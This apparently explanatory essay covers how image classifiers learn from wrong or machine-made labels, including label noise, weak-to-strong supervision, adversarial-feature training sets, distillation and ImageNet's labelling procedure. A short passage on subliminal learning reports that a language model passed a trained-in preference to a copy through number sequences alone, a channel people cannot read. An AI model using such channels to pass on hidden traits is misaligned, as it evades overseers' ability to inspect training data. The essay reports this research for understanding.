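To check that alignment caused the faster training, the researchers drew new filters at random with the same pattern of variation as the trained filters. In a small CNN, these gave almost all of the benefit. They then calculated filters for three layers directly from the pictures, without using random labels. After 100 steps of training on real labels, this network scored 40 per cent on new pictures, compared with 31 per cent for a network with ordinary starting weights. After 1,000 steps the lead had narrowed to 56 per cent against 53.

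Training on random labels can also do harm. When the researchers changed the scale of the starting weights and the number of random classes, the same VGG16 design learned its second task more slowly than a fresh network because its later layers had become too specialised. Units in these networks output zero unless their input is positive. After the switch, many units in the later layers output zero for nearly all the new pictures. Such a unit passes no gradient back to its own weights, so it may never recover. Making the layers wider reduced the problem by leaving more working units. These slowdowns were rare across the experiments, but in the VGG16 examples, networks first trained on random labels reached lower final accuracy on real labels, even when they had trained faster.

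This supports the view that a network learns something from pictures whatever their labels. But the proof concerns how small patches of pixels vary, which is far from a concept, and a network could learn that variation equally well from pictures with no animals in them.

### Errors that cancel out and errors that do not

Most datasets contain some wrong labels. Suppose someone redraws half of the CIFAR-10 labels uniformly from the ten classes. A tenth of the redrawn labels will be right by chance, so the right class has 55 per cent of the labels and each of the other nine has 5 per cent. The best output for a clear picture of a dog is then 0.55 for dog and 0.05 for each other class. If they redraw a fraction r of the labels, the right class has a share of 1 − r + r/10 and each other class has r/10, so the right class has the largest share as long as r is less than 1.

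Suppose that annotators label 60 per cent of huskies "malamute", and that the pictures give no clue which ones. The best output for any husky is then a 0.6 probability of malamute, so a classifier that learned these probabilities perfectly would misclassify every husky. In a dataset of 1,000 equally common classes, the annotators' mistake would affect only 0.06 per cent of the labels. Collecting more labels in the same way would make the classifier more likely to choose malamute.

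Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, when label errors are uniformly random, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grows. This holds if the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes the limit is 90 per cent, the point at which the right label is no more common than any other.

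In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how close real networks come to this with limited data. They kept all the correctly labelled pictures and added many more with random labels. The easiest of their three datasets was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Random labels added per correct one | Share of labels that are right | Share for each wrong class | Accuracy on clean test pictures |
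|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% (right class among top five) |

This works because each training step moves the outputs towards the one-hot targets. With ten equally likely labels, random targets average 0.1 for every class, so they push the outputs towards an even spread. The correct labels, however, all push towards the right class. The effects of the random labels cancel more fully when each training step averages over more pictures, which fits Rolnick and colleagues' finding that larger batches made training more robust.

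Networks can tolerate random labels, but they need more correct labels as the proportion of random ones rises. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, each random label replaced a true one, and test error rose steadily as they replaced more. Rolnick and colleagues argue that losing correct labels does more damage than adding wrong ones.

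The results were essentially the same when the researchers put the random labels on fresh MNIST pictures instead of repeating the same picture many times with different labels. The repetition might have made the task easier, because it prevented a network from memorising a single wrong answer for each picture.

They also made some wrong labels more common than others, for instance by favouring the digits that a network most often confuses. With twenty noisy labels for each correct one, accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was about as likely as the right one. The husky calculation predicts this. However, these errors depended only on the class, so a badly written 4 was no more likely than a neat one to have the label "9". A person would make that mistake mainly on the badly written 4.

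### Right labels first, wrong labels later

A network with enough weights can eventually fit the wrong labels too, but it usually fits the right ones first. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) reports that networks begin by predicting the true class even for many wrongly labelled pictures, and memorise the wrong labels only later. The same two phases can be proved to occur in simple linear models. In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025), a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes from cars with some of the labels wrong. Its agreement with the wrong labels fell to zero early in training and then gradually rose.

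Suppose that 90 of 100 similar photographs of beagles are labelled "dog" and ten are labelled "cat". At first the network treats them all alike, and its output moves toward "dog" because most of them have that label. When the output for dog reaches 0.9, the two groups balance, because each "dog" photograph pulls it up with a strength of 0.1 and each "cat" photograph pulls it down with a strength of 0.9. The network can then reduce its loss further only by finding something that distinguishes the ten mislabelled photographs, such as a collar or a few odd pixels. As it does so, the correctly labelled photographs contribute less to the gradient.

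*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) describes this later stage, in which mislabelled pictures come to dominate training. Many methods for cleaning datasets exploit the order of fitting by discarding pictures that still have a high loss after a short period of training. That period must be long enough for the network to learn the correct labels properly, but short enough that it has not started memorising the wrong ones.

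Because most similar pictures have the right label, a network in the early phase can give a mislabelled picture the class the annotators intended, as the picture-based account predicts. In the husky example, most of the labels are wrong, so the network would learn "malamute" first, and a cleaning method might throw out the correct labels.

### Mistakes made by people

Human mistakes lie somewhere between the random labels and the huskies. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. Three people labelled each picture, which is only 32 pixels square. In the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, a label counts as wrong if it differs from the official one. About 18 per cent of individual labels were wrong, and a majority vote reduced this to 9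 per cent. The researchers also made a deliberately bad set by choosing a wrong label wherever at least one of the three people had given one, which made 40 per cent of the labels wrong.

For comparison, they made synthetic labels that confused each pair of classes exactly as often as people had, but placed the errors on randomly chosen pictures within each class. They trained a ResNet-34 on the human labels and another on the synthetic ones. A ResNet-34 trained on the official labels scored 92.9 per cent on the test pictures.

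| Labels used | Wrong labels | Test accuracy, human errors | Test accuracy, synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| First answer | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| Wrong answer where available | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

With the majority vote, human errors lowered accuracy by about five points and synthetic errors by less than one. The two sets of labels had the same rates of confusion between classes, so the difference must come from which pictures had the wrong labels. People make mistakes on ambiguous or misleading pictures, and these pictures often resemble one another. When Wei and colleagues sorted the pictures of each class into five groups by their representations, the pattern of mistakes varied between the groups far more than expected by chance. The network also memorised wrong human labels more readily than wrong synthetic ones.

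In a companion dataset with 100 classes, the most common answer for pine trees, shrews and streetcars was a wrong class, as in the husky example. Other answers counted as errors are open to dispute. When a photograph showed a man holding a flatfish, the official label was "flatfish" but people tended to answer "man".

The gap between human and synthetic errors shrank to 1.2 points for ordinary training when there were 100 classes. DivideMix, a method that identifies pictures that are probably mislabelled and learns from them without relying on their labels, scored 92.6 per cent even on the worst CIFAR-10N labels. So the pictures often contain enough information to overcome human errors, but ordinary training does not make full use of it.

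More recent results are mixed. *LARP* (2025), a study of how to filter out bad data without knowing which learning method will use the rest, found similar behaviour with the first-answer labels from CIFAR-10N and with uniformly random errors. This does not contradict the accuracy gap that Wei and colleagues found, because *LARP* measured the performance lost to filtering. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) generates label errors that depend on the image and compares them with records of human disagreement. Mild corruptions generally came closest to the human pattern.

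*Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) tries to detect memorisation by measuring how much each training picture contributes to a statistic of the network's gradients. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, the pictures with the largest contributions had very often been mislabelled by people. Over the whole dataset, though, a mislabelled picture ranked above a correctly labelled one only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This may be because a network does not have to memorise a human error individually if many similar pictures have the same wrong label.

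### A strong student with a weak teacher

Wrong labels can also come from a weaker network. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used such labels to model a future problem in which people would have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Most of their experiments used language models, but one used ImageNet.

The supervisor was AlexNet, which classified 56.6 per cent of the pictures correctly. It labelled 40,000 pictures for two stronger students, which the researchers tested on 10,000 others. Both students had already learned representations from pictures without class labels, using a method called DINO. The researchers kept these representations fixed and trained only a final layer on AlexNet's labels. To find the highest accuracy each student could reach with this setup, they also trained the same layer on the true labels.

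| Student | Supervisor | Student trained on supervisor's labels | Ceiling | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students did better than their supervisor, AlexNet, which had produced their labels. The last column gives each student's gain over the supervisor as a share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. The students had already learned a useful way to group images from the images themselves, and AlexNet's labels were accurate enough to attach class numbers to many of the groups.

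The students must also have kept some of AlexNet's mistakes, since the better one fell more than ten points short of its ceiling. Burns and colleagues do not report what share of the mistakes the students repeated for images. But AlexNet was wrong on 43.4 per cent of pictures and the better student on 35.8 per cent, so if the test pictures were the same, that student repeated at most about four fifths of AlexNet's mistakes. In the language, chess and preference tasks, the researchers measured how often student and supervisor agreed. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. The real students often agreed more than that, so they had copied some of the supervisor's errors. Larger students copied fewer. Where the gap between student and supervisor was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted the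 supervisor's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of error while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same. In one test on science questions, the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could easily reproduce its mistakes. The student improved little on its supervisor, but did much better when the researchers replaced these mistakes with random ones. In a more extreme version, they wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, and the students barely improved on the supervisor.

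Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, give a geometric explanation. Suppose the student can express the true rule, and can also express any blend of two rules it can express. If the supervisor's labels lie outside this set of rules, the student learns the nearest rule inside it, which is closer to the truth because the student cannot express some of the supervisor's mistakes. Its gain is at least as large as its remaining disagreement with the supervisor. The theorem uses a variant of the usual loss that reverses the roles of prediction and label, so it does not directly cover ordinary training.

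Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, repeated the ImageNet experiment with similar results. Their AlexNet supervisor scored 54.9 per cent, the student 66.8 and the ceiling 74.5, so the student recovered about 61 per cent of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling. But when they used ImageNet pictures with added blur, noise or other corruptions, which AlexNet had not seen in training, the student did worse than AlexNet on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption.

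The same happened to varying degrees on other unfamiliar pictures. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the student scored 46.8 per cent, the supervisor 43.8 and the ceiling 94.8. On satellite images from a different period, the student scored 25.7 per cent, the supervisor 26.2 and the ceiling 59.7. Jeon and colleagues improved the results by combining several supervisors and adjusting the weight of each during training, but a large gap remained on these datasets.

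*Vision Superalignment* (2024) also found that most teaching methods brought no real improvement when the teacher, a small network called MobileNetV2, was much weaker than the student, a ResNet-50. The two methods that worked included the student's own predictions in the training target, so the student could keep a confident answer that differed from the teacher's.

AlexNet's mistakes may also differ from those of human supervisors. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, and so could imitate human errors more easily than their student models imitated the errors of a weaker network. The DINO students had never learned from human answers, so their success provides little evidence about models that predict human thinking well.

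## Labels written by another network: training sets that look wrong to people and still teach

AlexNet labeled more than half of the ImageNet pictures correctly, so networks trained on its labels had plenty of correct examples to learn from. Other researchers have built training sets in which all or almost all of the labels look wrong to people. New networks trained on these sets still classify ordinary photographs much better than chance, which networks trained on random labels cannot do. The wrong-looking labels work because they match another network's answers.

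### Altering a picture to fit a wrong label

An *adversarial example* is a picture that someone has changed very slightly so that a network misclassifies it. People usually cannot see the change, as in the picture of a panda that a network classified as a gibbon.

Making an adversarial example resembles training, except that the program keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels. It calculates how the loss for a wrong class, say "dog", depends on each pixel of a cat picture, and adjusts the pixels step by step to lower that loss, keeping the total change within a set limit.

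In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built a training set from adversarial examples, using a network trained normally on CIFAR-10. For each training picture they chose a target class, altered the picture until the network assigned it to that class, and recorded the target as the label. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, they limited the square root of the summed squared changes to 0.5. Spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values, that is a change of about 0.009 each, or just over two of the 255 steps in brightness. An altered picture of a cat still looks like a cat, but its label might be "dog".

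They then trained a new network on only these pictures and labels, and tested it on ordinary pictures with their ordinary labels. They drew the targets at random in one version and used a fixed permutation in another, moving every label to the next class in the list, so that every cat is labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones.

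| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed permutation | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The result in the last row is the strangest. A person who studied the permuted training set by eye would conclude that "deer" means cat, and would then get every test picture wrong. The network could have learned the same rule, which fits the training labels perfectly. But it put 43.7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test pictures in their ordinary class, so the altered cat pictures must have had something in common with pictures of real deer that people do not see.

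### Features that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues call these hidden signals *useful but non-robust features*. A feature, in their definition, is any function f that turns a picture into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. To test whether it is robust, suppose an adversary changes each picture in the most damaging way the limit allows, and take the average again:

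E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ]

A useful but non-robust feature has a positive average on ordinary pictures and a negative one after these changes.

A made-up example shows how a feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose every dog picture contains a faint fixed pattern that raises half of its 3,072 values by 0.01 and lowers the other half by 0.01, and every cat picture contains the reverse. Each value also varies independently, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The feature adds up the values that the dog pattern raises and subtracts those it lowers. This total averages 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.7 for dogs and −30.7 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.25 × √3,072 = 13.9, so its sign identifies 98.7 per cent of the pictures. After rescaling, the average of y·f(x) is 0.91. But an adversary who shifts every value by 0.02 against the pattern, about five brightness steps, moves the average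 total for dogs from 30.7 to −30.7, and the average of y·f(x) becomes −0.91. Real pixels are not independent, but the same thing can happen whenever a signal too faint to notice in any one place extends over a whole picture.

A non-robust feature lowers the training loss as much as an equally predictive visible feature, such as a tail or a pair of ears. In a cat picture altered towards "dog" and labelled "dog", the visible features still fit a cat, but some of the non-robust features fit the label. A network that links those features to the label can then use them to recognise ordinary dogs.

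This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures, as one would expect if those designs tend to pick up the same features as the ResNet-50.

Part of the random-target result has a plainer explanation. Altering a picture towards "dog" may also make it very slightly more dog-like in visible ways. Because random targets are otherwise unrelated to the visible content, a network can learn from even this slight resemblance. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured the effect using ten features that small changes cannot reverse. A simple classifier trained on only these features of the random-target pictures scored 23.5 per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures,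 where guessing gives 10. More elaborate features might reveal more leakage. When trained on the permuted set, the same kind of classifier scored only 6.81 per cent, because the visible features there point to the wrong class. The permuted set's 43.7 per cent is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the random set's higher 63.3.

### Every label a mistake

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar effect with ordinary photographs, so the altered pictures were not necessary. The online journal Distill published his article in a collection of comments on Ilyas and colleagues' paper.

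Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, after which it classified 63.1 per cent of the test pictures correctly. He then kept only the training pictures this network got wrong and labelled each with the network's answer. This gave him 18,768 unaltered photographs, all wrongly labelled. A new ResNet-18, trained from random weights on these alone, scored 49.7 per cent on the ordinary test set.

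A new network could learn from Wallace's labels because the errors depended on the picture and not just its class. If the errors had been random within each class, the best output for a clear picture of a dog would give "dog" a probability of zero, because no dog in the set has that label. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues suggest that the first network might have associated green backgrounds with frogs and so labelled a horse in a field "frog". A new network that learns this association from the horse will classify many frogs correctly.

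Wallace describes this as a form of *distillation*, in which one network learns to behave like another by training on its answers. The first network's rule gives the recorded label for all 18,768 training pictures and classifies 63.1 per cent of test pictures correctly. A second network that learns part of this rule will do better than chance, even if the labels look wrong to people. The permuted training set fits this description too, since the original network classifies the altered cats as "deer".

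A network can learn to classify digits from pictures of clothing. Wallace trained a network to read the handwritten digits of MNIST, with 99.1 per cent accuracy, and used it to label photographs of clothing. A dress might get the label 8. A new network trained only on the clothes and their digit labels classified 91.04 per cent of real digits correctly. The figure rose to 94.5 per cent when Wallace adjusted the clothing pictures to match the average brightness and contrast of the digits.

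Engstrom and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that their experiments work even when the two networks have different designs, so the student cannot simply be copying the original's weights and must be acquiring the features, as they had claimed. They add that ordinary training could be seen as distilling the features of the people who labelled the data.

### When agreement with a network teaches nothing

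Labels that agree with a trained network are not always enough to teach a new one. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that don't teach. He trained one ResNet-18 to attack and ten others from different random starting weights. He then altered each CIFAR-10 picture so that the network under attack assigned it to the next class in the list while the other ten still gave the true class. He labelled each altered picture with the next class. For comparison, he also made adversarial examples in the usual way, then trained a new network on each set.

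| Limit on the change | Method | Fools the original network | Fools a fresh network | Student's test answers in the ordinary class | Student's test answers in the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per pixel value | Usual | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Per pixel value | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Whole picture | Usual | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Whole picture | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

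The original network's predictions match nearly all the labels in every row. But the students trained on Nakkiran's pictures learned that cats are "deer", as a person would have. His alterations exploited quirks of one set of weights, which a new network doesn't tend to reproduce. The usual alterations also changed features that independently trained networks share.

Even then, with the usual method and a limit on each pixel value, more of the student's answers followed the visible pictures than the hidden features. Engstrom and colleagues report the opposite result in their own experiments, so which one the student follows more often seems to depend on how one alters the pictures.

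Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile even when the data contain no fragile features. He generated pictures that were all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and gave a tenth of them the wrong label. Brightness alone separates the classes, and a classifier that used it would withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But once a ResNet-18 had been trained to fit 99.9 per cent of the labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its answer on almost every test picture. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, and became fragile by memorising the wrong labels.

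Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant that *all* adversarial examples come from useful features. They also saw Nakkiran's result as support for their view, because the pictures that did not fool other networks also did not teach them.

Nakkiran also concluded from the original experiment that a network trained on correctly labelled pictures can still learn to mislabel ordinary ones. Training does not depend on the names of the classes, so shifting all the labels in the permuted set back by one place does not change what the network learns about the pictures. Each altered cat now has its correct label, "cat", but the network will tend to call ordinary cats "bird" and ordinary dogs "deer". Based on the figures from Ilyas and colleagues, it would give this shifted answer 43.7 per cent of the time, although anyone who inspected the training set would find nothing wrong with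 it.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measure how much an adversarial example relies on features that networks share. They train four more networks of the same design from different starting weights and measure how much the alteration changes these networks' average output. They then divide that change by the typical difference in output between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the alteration affects the other networks about as much as a real change of class. If the score is near 0, the example fools only the network under attack, and they call it an *adversarial bug*.

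On CIFAR-10, 64.3 per cent of successful adversarial examples scored below 0.1 when each pixel value could change by at most one brightness step, but only 0.2 per cent did when the limit was eight steps. So attackers limited to very small changes mostly find bugs, while those allowed larger changes mostly alter shared features. Bugs are also easily undone by a random crop, rotation or change of colour. After such a change, 85.7 per cent of the bugs that Crawford and colleagues made with Nakkiran's method went back to their original class, whereas 95.1 per cent of ordinary adversarial examples kept the false one.

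Crawford and colleagues also repeated the training experiments. Students scored 62.0 per cent with random targets and 33.4 per cent with a permutation, but only 11.3 and 7.8 per cent when the alterations were bugs. These results are strong evidence against the claim that any set of answers from one network will teach another. Whether a student learns from the answers depends on whether it tends to find the features behind them.

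### An explanation without features

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, explain Ilyas and colleagues' result geometrically. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and natural photographs lie on or near a thin surface in the space of all possible images. According to this model, a network first moves its category boundary close to that surface, then bends the boundary slightly to put each group of training pictures on the correct side, which leaves shallow dimples. An adversarial change pushes a picture off the surface and across the nearby boundary. This would explain why the change can be so small and looks like noise rather than the target class.

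Suppose a network separates cats from guacamole with a boundary that passes 1 unit below the surface at the cats and 1 unit above it at the guacamole, and everything above the boundary counts as cat. The alterations move the cats to 2 units below the surface, where they are labelled "guacamole", and the guacamole to 2 units above it, where it is labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images has to place its boundary above the altered cats and below the altered guacamole. If it also leaves a gap of 1 unit, its boundary is 1 unit below the surface at the cats and 1 unit above it at the guacamole, the same as the original. An ordinary cat lies on the surface, above this boundary, so the new network classifies it as a cat.

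The argument doesn't require the off-surface directions to carry any information about cats, but it does assume that a new network will arrange its boundary in the same way. Shamir and colleagues leave open why adversarial examples carry over from one network to another. Nakkiran's altered pictures had also crossed the original boundary, yet his student networks did not recover it. Wallace's photographs were unaltered, so they stayed on the surface. Shamir and colleagues regard their model as compatible with the feature-based account, and associate the non-robust features with directions that lead off the surface.

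### Artefacts, or properties people cannot see?

If networks do use predictive features invisible to people, those features may be real properties of the things in the pictures or *artefacts*, by-products of the way a network processes its input. Buckner (2020) raises this question in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. Success on new pictures does not settle it, because artefacts can be predictive too. For example, a lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the sun was, although nothing in the scene had the flare's shape. Buckner's own example is a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight used to give him migraine auras when he cycled through it. He had them nowhere else in the country, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

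A property that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact. Many birds have one more type of colour receptor than we do, so they may see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us.

Buckner connects the question to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so Goodman asked why we should predict that the next one will be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution made people notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner observes that this is a reason to trust the features people notice, but not to reject other features that predict equally well.

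He suggests that a feature is less likely to be an artefact if very different methods of analysis all find it, or if intervening on it changes something else in the world.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) provides the kind of evidence Buckner asks for. It tested robust and non-robust features with three methods that learn from pictures without class labels. Robust features worked almost as well as natural pictures, but non-robust features were hardly usable, even though they predict well in ordinary training. Adversarial examples made for one method also rarely worked on the others. This favours the view that non-robust features are artefacts of training on labels, but it does not settle the question, because a method that never receives labels may discard a faint pattern that is useful only for separating the classes.

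Buckner adds that whether something counts as an artefact depends on one's purpose. A film director, for example, may want lens flares. People usually label images to pass on a concept. A faint texture could be a real property of the dog photographs in CIFAR-10 without being part of what annotators mean by "dog".

### What the wrong answers reveal

Wallace's labels recorded only the class that the first network ranked highest. The probabilities it gave to all the classes contain much more. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, note that a network may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far higher one than of being a carrot. They train a small student to reproduce all the probabilities of a larger teacher. The student's target is then a soft label, which shows how the teacher relates the classes to one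 another. (Soft labels can also come from groups of people.)

The difficulty is that the interesting probabilities are often too small to affect the loss. For one handwritten 2, a teacher might give 3 a probability of one in a million and 7 one in a billion. For another 2 it might be the other way round. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide all the outputs by a number T, the *temperature*, before applying the softmax:

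q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If 2, 3 and 7 were the only classes, a temperature of 20 would change the probabilities for the 2 that looks more like a 3 to about 0.54 for 2, 0.27 for 3 and 0.19 for 7. The target now clearly shows that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. The student trains at the same temperature and uses a temperature of 1 after training.

The teacher made 67 errors on MNIST's 10,000 test digits. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained only on hard labels, and 74 when also trained on the teacher's soft labels.

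Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training pictures. The student still classified most of the 3s in the test set correctly, and most of its mistakes came from a constant in the output for 3 that was much too low. After they raised this constant by 3.5, a value they chose by looking at the test results, the student got 98.6 per cent of the 3s right. It had learned about 3s from the labels on thousands of 2s, 5s and 8s, which included a number for how much each picture resembled a 3. Hard labels would have shown only that these pictures were not 3s.

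### Learning digits from outputs that are not about digits

Soft labels still refer to the classes that the student has to learn, but in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues trained students on outputs with no connection to those classes. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), which summarises the result for digits, a student learned from three such outputs to classify more than half of the MNIST test set correctly.

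Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times with different random choices. Their network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones that stood for nothing. They trained the teacher on real digits using only the ten digit outputs. The three extra outputs had no target, but they changed anyway because they depended on the same inner layers. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher. It trained only on pictures of random noise, and its only target was the teacher's probabilities over the three extra outputs. On real digits, the student's digit outputs were right 55.28 per cent of the time on average, with individual runs between 26 and 76 per cent.

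The shared starting weights are essential. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran a version with a different network in which the student scored 75.16 per cent. A student with different starting weights scored 9.52 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The learning took place in the inner layers. When Li and colleagues froze these and let only the weights of the extra outputs change, the score was 8.37 per cent. When they froze the output weights instead, it was 73.11.

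A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let g be the gradient of the digit loss at the shared starting weights, so that one training step of size a changes the teacher's weights by −a g. For a given noise picture, let J be the table of how much each weight affects each of the three extra outputs. The teacher's step changes these outputs by about −a J g. The student reduces its squared distance from the teacher's new outputs with a step of size b, which changes its weights by −ab JᵀJ g. To find the effect on the digit loss, multiply this change by g:

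−ab gᵀJᵀJ g = −ab |J g|²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step either lowers the digit loss or leaves it unchanged, even though the student is trained without digit images or digit labels. If the two networks start from different weights, the difference between their outputs mostly reflects their random starts, and the argument fails.

Another, simpler obstacle is that the student's digit outputs receive no gradient in this experiment, so their weights stay at their random starting values. These weights can work with inner layers like the teacher's only because the teacher's digit outputs started from the same values.

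The calculation covers one small step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's gradient pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition on 78 per cent of steps. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Yet when they removed the helpful part from each step, digit accuracy fell to 10.14 per cent, while the student still matched the three extra outputs just as well.

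In Li and colleagues' experiments, networks also learned more from noise than from real digits, perhaps because random pixels affect more of the inner units. Accuracy rose steeply with the number of extra outputs and levelled off somewhere between five and ten.

The effect also occurs in language models. Li and colleagues instructed a language model to prefer cats and had it write sequences of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1 per cent of answers, against 2.9 per cent for a copy trained on numbers from a model without the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share the inner structure that turns a preference into slight shifts in the numbers. Shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, which suggests that they contain no message about cats that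 another reader could decode.

What a network's labels can teach therefore depends on the network learning from them. Another classifier can use Wallace's horse labeled "frog" as an example of the first network's rule, even though a person would consider the label a mistake. A student network can learn such a rule even if its starting weights and design differ from the first network's, as long as the two tend to pick up the same features. If they share the same starting weights, the student can also learn from outputs that do not correspond to any class.

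Human annotators share no starting weights with the classifiers trained on their labels, so these experiments give no reason to expect subliminal learning from those labels. It is still fair to compare ordinary training to distillation, but the comparison covers annotators' mistakes as well as their knowledge. If annotators tend to label animals on green backgrounds as frogs, a network can learn that tendency from them as readily as it learned it from another network.

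## ImageNet: how the labels were made and what models learned from the procedure

ImageNet's labelling procedure is well documented. In 2020, two groups of researchers showed ImageNet pictures to new annotators and traced some of what classifiers had learned to particular steps in the procedure.

### A class name, a search, and a yes or no

The classes come from WordNet, a database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms, one for each concept. Its roughly 80,000 noun sets are arranged in a hierarchy, so that "husky" comes under "working dog", then "dog", then "canine". *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) set out to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 pictures each. The contest used 1,000 of these concepts. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the organisers chose the first list at random, removed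 obscure entries, and in 2012 replaced 90 classes with dog breeds. They also made sure that no class stood above another in the hierarchy, so "dog" could not be a class alongside "beagle".

To find pictures, the team sent each concept's synonyms to several image search engines. They also ran queries that added words from higher in the hierarchy, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them more than 10,000 candidate pictures per concept. Each picture's proposed label was the concept whose query had returned it.

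Most of the candidate pictures were wrong. In the slides *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, Fei-Fei Li (2010) reports that on average 26 per cent of the pictures for a mammal were correct, with 80 per cent for the bottlenose dolphin and 4 per cent for the walrus. One person judging two pictures a second would have needed about 19 years to check everything the team planned to collect, so the team hired more than 25,000 workers on Mechanical Turk.

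A worker saw the definition of one concept, a link to its Wikipedia page and a grid of candidate pictures, and marked every picture that contained the object, however cluttered the scene. Some workers skipped the definition, so the team added a quiz about it. (One of WordNet's senses of "keyboard" is a set of hooks for hanging keys.)

Several workers judged each picture, and the number of votes it needed depended on the concept. For each concept, at least ten people first voted on a sample of pictures, and the team used their votes to calculate how likely a picture was to show the concept given each combination of answers. With two votes in favour and none against, a picture was 97 per cent likely to show a cat, but only 83 per cent likely to show a Burmese cat. Workers then voted on each remaining picture until the confidence reached a set threshold.

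The workers could only accept or reject a picture for one class, and they did not know what the other classes were. If a search for "computer mouse" returned a photograph of a whole desk, they could confirm that it contained a mouse, but they could not move it to "desk" or "monitor". They rejected about three quarters of the mammal pictures, so they had a great deal of influence over which pictures entered the dataset. But the search query alone determined the label of each accepted picture.

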